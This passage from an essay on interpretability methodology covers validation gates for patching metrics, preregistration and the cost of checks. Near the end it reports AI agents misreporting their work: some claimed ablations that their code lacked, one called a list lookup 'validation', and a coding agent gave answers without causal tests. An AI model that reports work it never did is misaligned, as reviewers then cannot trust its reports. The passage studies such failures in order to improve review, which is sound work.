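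A near miss deserves different treatment from a clear failure. *Test, then Route* tested whether a single layer carries the rule's condition separately from the answer word, and required a score of 0.6. Qwen3-8B scored 0.57 with Tamil prompts. With at most 256 items, the standard error is about 0.03, so the shortfall could easily be chance. The researchers attributed it to their method of selecting the layer, since a neighbouring layer passed, but they still counted it as a failure and reported 17 passes out of 18.

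A third outcome would handle such cases better. The metric passes if its whole confidence interval lies above the minimum, fails if the whole interval lies below it, and is otherwise unresolved. With 50 prompts of each kind and a measured AUROC of 0.80, the metric would pass if the minimum were 0.70 but be unresolved if it were 0.80. If the result is unresolved, the researcher can add prompts, provided they set the maximum number beforehand. Adding a few at a time until the metric passes would make a false pass much more likely.

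### Held-out controls and rules fixed in advance

Researchers usually try several versions of a metric, and testing them all on the same prompts makes it more likely that one passes the check by chance. If five versions each have a true AUROC of 0.70, and the check requires 0.75 on 50 positives and 50 controls, each version has a 17% chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes would be about 60% if their errors were independent. Because the versions share prompts, their errors are correlated, so the real chance is lower but still above 17%. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing the metric on one set of positives and controls, then applying the check once to a second, unused set.

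The second set should differ in kind from the first, because new prompts from the same template can share the flaw that the gate is meant to catch. *Test, then Route* trained a method to find a direction in the model's activity that switches the answer between "dog" and "cat". The direction worked on every held-out prompt that used those words, in all three models, but it almost never worked on a different pair of words. Without that second test, the paper would have reported a direction tied to two particular words as a general routing mechanism.

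A careful split between fitting prompts and test prompts can still fail. Kadu and colleagues separated the two, but in 72 of 185 runs at least one test prompt produced exactly the same patched activations as a fitting prompt. Mayner's plan for a 67-million-parameter language model required the two sets to come from different documents, but the source text had no document labels. Mayner gave no verdict on the original question. Instead, before computing any test results, Mayner committed to a new protocol with a weaker split and presented its result as the answer to a different question.

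Writing such rules down early keeps failures visible. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), a study of small transformers, argues that a claim that misses a numerical bar set beforehand "cannot be silently re-scoped to a weaker form". It credits this practice with several of its most useful findings, including that attribution patching ranked components in roughly the opposite order to real patching near the end of training.

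For an effect metric, the record should state the exact formula, how the researcher will choose and label the controls, the number of prompts, the cut-off, and what the researcher will do if the metric fails. It also needs a date that others can verify. Kadu and colleagues froze the plan, prompts and analysis code for their replication and recorded digital fingerprints of them before running the model on the new prompts. For another comparison in the same paper, they committed the plan and the results to version control together, and they acknowledge that nobody can verify which came first.

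A rule fixed in advance can still be too easy to satisfy. One criterion in that replication required the typical interaction to stay below 0.10 logits, but Kadu and colleagues set this limit after their exploratory runs gave a median of 0.007. The typical interaction in the new data could have been more than ten times that median and still passed. Kadu and colleagues disclose this and put more weight on their second criterion, which required interactions below 1% of the range of the head's own effect. The eight templates scored between 0.52% and 0.88%, much closer to the limit.

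## What such rules cost exploratory research

A validation check strict enough to stop bad searches will also stop some good ones. This mostly hinders exploratory patching, because researchers have to pass the check when they know least about the behaviour.

### Controls that come too early

A researcher can't write a hard control without some idea of what the behaviour depends on. Heimersheim and Nanda list five ways to corrupt an IOI prompt, each suited to tracing something different. In the sentence about Mary and John, changing the second "John" to "Mary" changes both the correct answer and its position. Swapping the first two names as well changes the answer but keeps its position. A researcher who doesn't yet suspect that the model tracks position has no reason to prefer either version.

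Refusal is an easier case because researchers had already collected harmless requests that models refuse, whereas no comparable collection exists for a newly noticed behaviour.

The statisticians Gelman and Loken describe the same difficulty in their own applied work: "Our most important hypotheses could never have been formulated ahead of time." *Preregistering NLP research* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021), which supports advance planning, quotes this remark and agrees that it also holds for research on language technology. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) gives an example. A well-known study of multilingual BERT, an older model trained on many languages, found that knowledge learned in one language carried over to others, even across scripts, and that this worked best between languages with similar structure.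 The researchers could hardly have predicted those findings, or even that they should measure similarity of structure.

Controls written too early are also more likely to be wrong. Suppose a metric's true AUROC is 0.80, but a fifth of the controls actually show the behaviour and score like ordinary positives. The measured value is then:

$$0.8 \times 0.80 + 0.2 \times 0.50 = 0.74$$

With a cut-off of 0.75, the gate would probably reject this metric, even though the fault is in the labels. Adding more prompts with the same labelling errors would make the mistaken rejection more certain.

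A check against known components can fail for a similar reason. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that explains what each component of a circuit does, and compared its answers with published ones. Earlier work had described head 2.6 of Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this, so the researchers examined 150 ordinary texts and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. A rule requiring agreement with the published label would have penalised the more careful answer.

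Wrongful rejection matters more in exploration than in confirmation. *On "confirmatory" methodological research in statistics and related fields* (Lange, Wilcke and colleagues, 2025) describes the two as ends of a continuum. Researchers near the exploratory end mainly want to avoid missing something that might work, while those near the confirmatory end mainly want to weed out false positives. Requiring a metric to pass validation before it is used in a search applies the confirmatory standard to exploratory work.

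### Twelve analyses of the same head

Rules that require validation first also tend to commit researchers to one metric, which can hide effects that another would show. In Zhang and Nanda's experiments, a researcher who used only probability would have missed negative heads that were visible with logit difference.

Researchers can avoid this by computing many metrics for every patch, as Heimersheim and Nanda advise. They treat agreement among metrics as stronger evidence than any single metric, and rely on logit difference when metrics disagree. Their list includes metrics that aren't based on the model's output. For example, a researcher could measure how strongly a name mover head attends to the indirect object to find the components that control that head.

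The usual reply is that more analyses give more chances of a false finding. Three metrics, two corruptions and two patching directions make 12 analyses of the same head. If the head has no effect, and each analysis has a 5% false-positive rate and is independent of the others, the chance of at least one false finding is:

$$1 - 0.95^{12} \approx 0.46$$

The real figure is probably lower, because the analyses share a model and many prompts, so their errors tend to coincide. But a researcher who runs all 12 and reports only the most striking result still has a false-positive rate well above 5%.

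Researchers can remove part of the problem by adopting Heimersheim and Nanda's preference for logit difference beforehand. That leaves only the two corruptions and two directions to vary, and the chance of at least one false positive falls to $1 - 0.95^4$, or 19%. They can still record the other metrics for generating ideas. Alternatively, they can keep all 12 analyses and require each to meet a threshold of 0.05/12, about 0.4%, which brings the overall rate back to 5% but makes weak effects harder to detect.

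Rubin (2020) argues in *Does Preregistration Improve the Credibility of Research Findings?* that the need to correct for multiple testing depends on the claim. The paper's example is a joke in which a researcher tests 20 colours of jelly bean for a link with acne and finds one only for green. Hiding the other 19 tests is misleading if the claim is that jelly beans of any colour are linked to acne, because all 20 tests bear on it. By the same reasoning, "this head matters for the task" needs a correction if any of the 12 analyses could have supported it, whereas "restoring this head raises the logit difference when the names are exchanged" needs none because it rests on one analysis. Rubin's distinction is sound for a single claim, but it doesn't help readers who see only the narrow claims that succeeded.

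*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) shows how far such choices can change a result. Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of an experiment that tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of an initial number to pull later estimates towards it. The versions varied the model, the system prompt, the questions, the distance of the anchor, how the model received it and the treatment of outliers. The results ranged from strong anchoring to strong reverse anchoring. A researcher could have picked three models that agreed and presented them as a robustness check.

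Vaccaro studied models' answers rather than their components, so the experiment doesn't show how much patching results would vary. But patching shares the two features that Vaccaro blames, since another run takes very little effort and researchers can defend many different set-ups.

### The debate over preregistration

Preregistration means publicly recording a study's hypotheses, methods and planned analysis before collecting the data. A gate on an effect metric is a small version of it, so the arguments about preregistration mostly apply to the gate too.

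Van Miltenburg and colleagues proposed preregistration for language-technology research. They drafted questions for researchers to answer before a study, such as what they will measure, how they will measure it and how they will test the hypothesis. They exempt exploratory work, and say that in their experience the paperwork adds little work to a project. When a hypothesis comes from existing data, they suggest confirming it on a new test set. They also favour registered reports, where a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish whatever the result.

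Søgaard and colleagues answer with a dialogue between two invented philosophers, Zeny, who supports preregistration, and Socart, who doubts it. Socart mainly worries that the exemption won't protect exploratory work in practice. If preregistered papers look more trustworthy and are easier to publish, supervisors will steer students towards studies they can preregister. Zeny replies that this bias would be welcome. Socart also warns that researchers can explore first, register only the hypothesis that worked and never mention the rest.

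In one of the dialogue's examples, two researchers expect the same technique to beat its rivals, but a different one wins. Ann publishes the result as though she had predicted it. Bob keeps adding datasets until his original favourite comes out ahead. Both mislead their readers, but Ann's paper at least reports the better technique. Søgaard and colleagues conclude that any system of preregistration should let researchers reclassify a study as exploratory when the plan fails, so that Ann can report her result honestly. A rule that requires researchers to validate an effect metric before using it needs to allow the same reclassification.

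After reviewing 17 supposed benefits of preregistration, Rubin makes a more basic objection. Preregistration lets readers compare what researchers did with what they had planned, but Rubin argues that readers learn more by comparing what researchers did with the reasonable alternatives, planned or not. This comparison requires a clear rationale, open data and code, and an analysis showing how the conclusion changes under other choices. Rubin argues that when those are available, the original plan adds nothing to the credibility of the findings.

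This argument applies well to patching. A reader who doubts a metric can rerun a sweep on a small model with a different metric, and the researcher can publish all 12 analyses with little more work than publishing one. Open code helps less with controls, because it may omit the prompts that the researcher discarded for scoring too high on the metric.

The code also has to run. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 interpretability projects, 20 by AI agents and 10 by people. More than 90% failed at least one item on a reproducibility checklist, often because of missing packages or errors in handling the model's internals. Many of these faults are minor, but readers need working code to test alternative metrics.

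Vaccaro accepts that open code lets others reproduce the final analysis, but points out that the code omits the failed attempts that came before it. Economists had argued that preregistration has little benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro draws the opposite conclusion, because expense used to limit how many versions a researcher could try and something else must now set that limit.

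Under Vaccaro's template, researchers disclose how many prompts and models they tried during development. The template also allows staged plans, in which researchers choose the next step after a pilot by a rule they wrote beforehand. For instance, they give the model more context if pilot accuracy is below 20% and switch to harder questions if it is above 90%. A staged plan would partly solve the problem of early controls, because the researcher could commit to a procedure for revising the controls after a pilot and then apply the check to the revised set.

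Vaccaro admits that detailed planning takes time and sometimes forces researchers to report analyses they have come to think inferior. Researchers can still explore freely as long as they label the work exploratory, which answers the fear that rules will forbid unexpected findings. Socart's prediction about incentives could still prove right, depending on how reviewers treat work with that label.

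### When the check costs more than the search

Whether a gate is worthwhile also depends on what it saves. If the metric is unfit and the gate catches it, the researcher avoids a wasted search. Against that, every project pays for the check, and some projects with a good metric lose results to a wrongful rejection. A gate before the search pays when:

$$q\,d\,S \;>\; C + (1-q)\,r\,V$$

Here $q$ is the chance that the metric is unfit, $d$ is the chance that the gate detects an unfit metric, and $r$ is the chance that the gate rejects a fit one. $S$ and $C$ are the resources used by the search and the check, and $V$ is the net value lost when the gate rejects a fit metric.

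All the numbers that follow are illustrative. Suppose 30% of metrics are unfit, the gate catches 80% of those, and a search takes 100 hours. The check takes 5 hours, and the gate rejects 10% of fit metrics, losing results worth 200 hours each time:

$$0.3 \times 0.8 \times 100 = 24 \qquad\qquad 5 + 0.7 \times 0.1 \times 200 = 19$$

The gate saves 5 hours per project on average. If automation cuts the search to 5 hours, the expected saving falls to 1.2 hours and the expected loss stays at 19, so the gate loses almost 18 hours per project. Even a gate that never rejected a good metric would lose time, because the check alone takes 5 hours. With the other numbers unchanged, the search has to take at least 79 hours for the gate to save time.

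Real searches often take little compute. Munigety's sweep of GPT-2 small took seven minutes. Researchers have also started automating the next stage, working out what the selected components do. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) had AI agents explain 84 small circuits. Fees for the three commercial models they used ranged from $0.40 to $1.76 per circuit. These circuits had two components on average, so explaining a larger one, such as the IOI circuit, would cost more. The agent that Haklay and colleagues built needed about 14 tool calls per component on published circuits of 8 to 64 components.

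Checking has not sped up at the same rate. In Bai and colleagues' study, human reviewers took an average of 2.2 hours to assess each project. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review of the field, describes automated interpretability as based on the assumption that manual analysis is the bottleneck. Tan argues in *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk about the same project as Bai and colleagues' paper, that the bottleneck has already moved to reviewing and trusting what the agents produce.

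The inequality leaves out the harm done by false claims. Suppose each claim based on an unfit metric costs other researchers 100 hours. A gate can prevent this either before the search or just before publication. The later gate saves no search time, but a wrongful rejection does less damage there, because the researcher still has the results and can publish them as exploratory. If that reduces the loss from 200 hours to 40, the average gains per project are:

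| Cost of search | Searches that lead to a claim | Gain from gating the search | Gain from gating the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | All | 29 hours | 16 hours |
| 100 hours | One in four | 11 hours | 4 hours |
| 5 hours | All | 6 hours | 16 hours |
| 5 hours | One in four | −12 hours | 4 hours |

If a search takes a lot of time or compute, it is better to validate the metric before starting. Validating later, before making a claim, is better for searches that take little of either, especially if most lead nowhere, because the researcher then checks only the metrics that support a claim.

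The result depends on how much harm a false claim does. If it wastes less than about 33 hours of other people's time, gating the claim also takes more time than it saves. Søgaard and colleagues make a similar argument about language technology. They think researchers in that field usually correct mistakes quickly, and that a false positive mostly wastes computing and working time. They would require preregistration only for confirmatory work in areas where errors are dangerous, such as medical or legal decision support.

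The weakest assumption in the model is that a rejected researcher gives up. A researcher who can repair the controls and try again loses a few days instead of the whole result, which makes the early gate more attractive. If wrongful rejections caused no loss, gating a 5-hour search would gain about 20 hours when every search leads to a claim, and about 2 hours when one in four does. Gating the claim would gain about 19 hours and 5 hours in the same two cases, so the later gate would keep its advantage only where most searches don't lead to a claim.

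### Three compromises

Researchers can keep exploration unrestricted by dividing the prompts. They search one part with any metric they like, use what they learn to write better controls, and then test the chosen metric and the resulting hypothesis on the other part. Lange and colleagues consider this separation essential, because data that suggested a hypothesis can't also provide an independent test of it. They regard the first evaluation of a new method as usually exploratory, since its inventors have usually tuned it on the same data and want it to succeed. The same applies when a researcher invents an effect metric and then reports its AUROC.

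These rules leave a smaller test set. With 200 positives and 200 controls, using half of each for exploration raises the standard error of the final check from 0.022 to 0.031 at an AUROC of 0.80. That loss is small if prompts are easy to write, but serious if the behaviour is rare.

Khan and colleagues found some evidence that free exploration and later testing both help. Their agent first examines a component without any hypothesis, then proposes one and tests it by intervening on the model. When they removed the initial examination, the agent's accuracy in describing the circuit's task fell by 2 to 18 percentage points, depending on the language model behind the agent. When they removed the test instead, accuracy fell by 1 to 14 points.

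A second compromise is to run the check but let researchers continue the search if the metric fails, as long as they report the failure. This avoids wrongful rejection, and a later reader may notice that the controls were at fault. However, it saves no search time and relies on people taking the warning seriously. Researchers also often leave their work unlabeled when labeling is voluntary. Lange and colleagues examined 115 recent biostatistics articles that tested statistical methods. None described any part of its own research as exploratory or confirmatory, and only one stated its hypotheses explicitly.

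Reporting failures matters more when agents do the work, because an agent can give a plausible answer without testing it. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of their circuits to Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, without a prescribed procedure. It described the task correctly about 77% of the time, as often as their structured agent did, but ran a causal test in only 15 cases. In 12 others it relied on observation, and in 4 it inferred the task from the examples without loading the model. Khan and colleagues want incomplete and failed experiments to stay visible to human reviewers.

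The third compromise requires the check only for claims, not for searches. It suits searches that need few resources and matches van Miltenburg and colleagues' distinction between exploratory and confirmatory work. It is hard to enforce, though, because a paper can describe a check that never took place. Tan reports that some agents claimed to have run ablations that were missing from their code, and that one agent's "validation" only looked up whether a component was on a list.

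Reviewing a claim before accepting it therefore requires examining the code. Bai and colleagues built an automated reviewer that reruns experiments, and it agreed with human reviewers on more than 80% of checklist items. When it could not see or run the code, agreement fell to about 45%. The full version found 67 of the 87 failures that people had identified and 51 that they had missed. Only one person reviewed each project, so the human list was probably incomplete.

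Automated reviewers could make it practical to check every claim, but they can't rely on agreement with published circuits. Haklay and colleagues found signs that the language model behind their agent had memorised at least one of the published analyses they used as a test. An agent that remembers the IOI circuit can name the right heads whatever metric it uses, so its success isn't evidence that the metric works. Separation on newly written controls is harder to achieve from memory, provided that the agent being tested did not write or label them.
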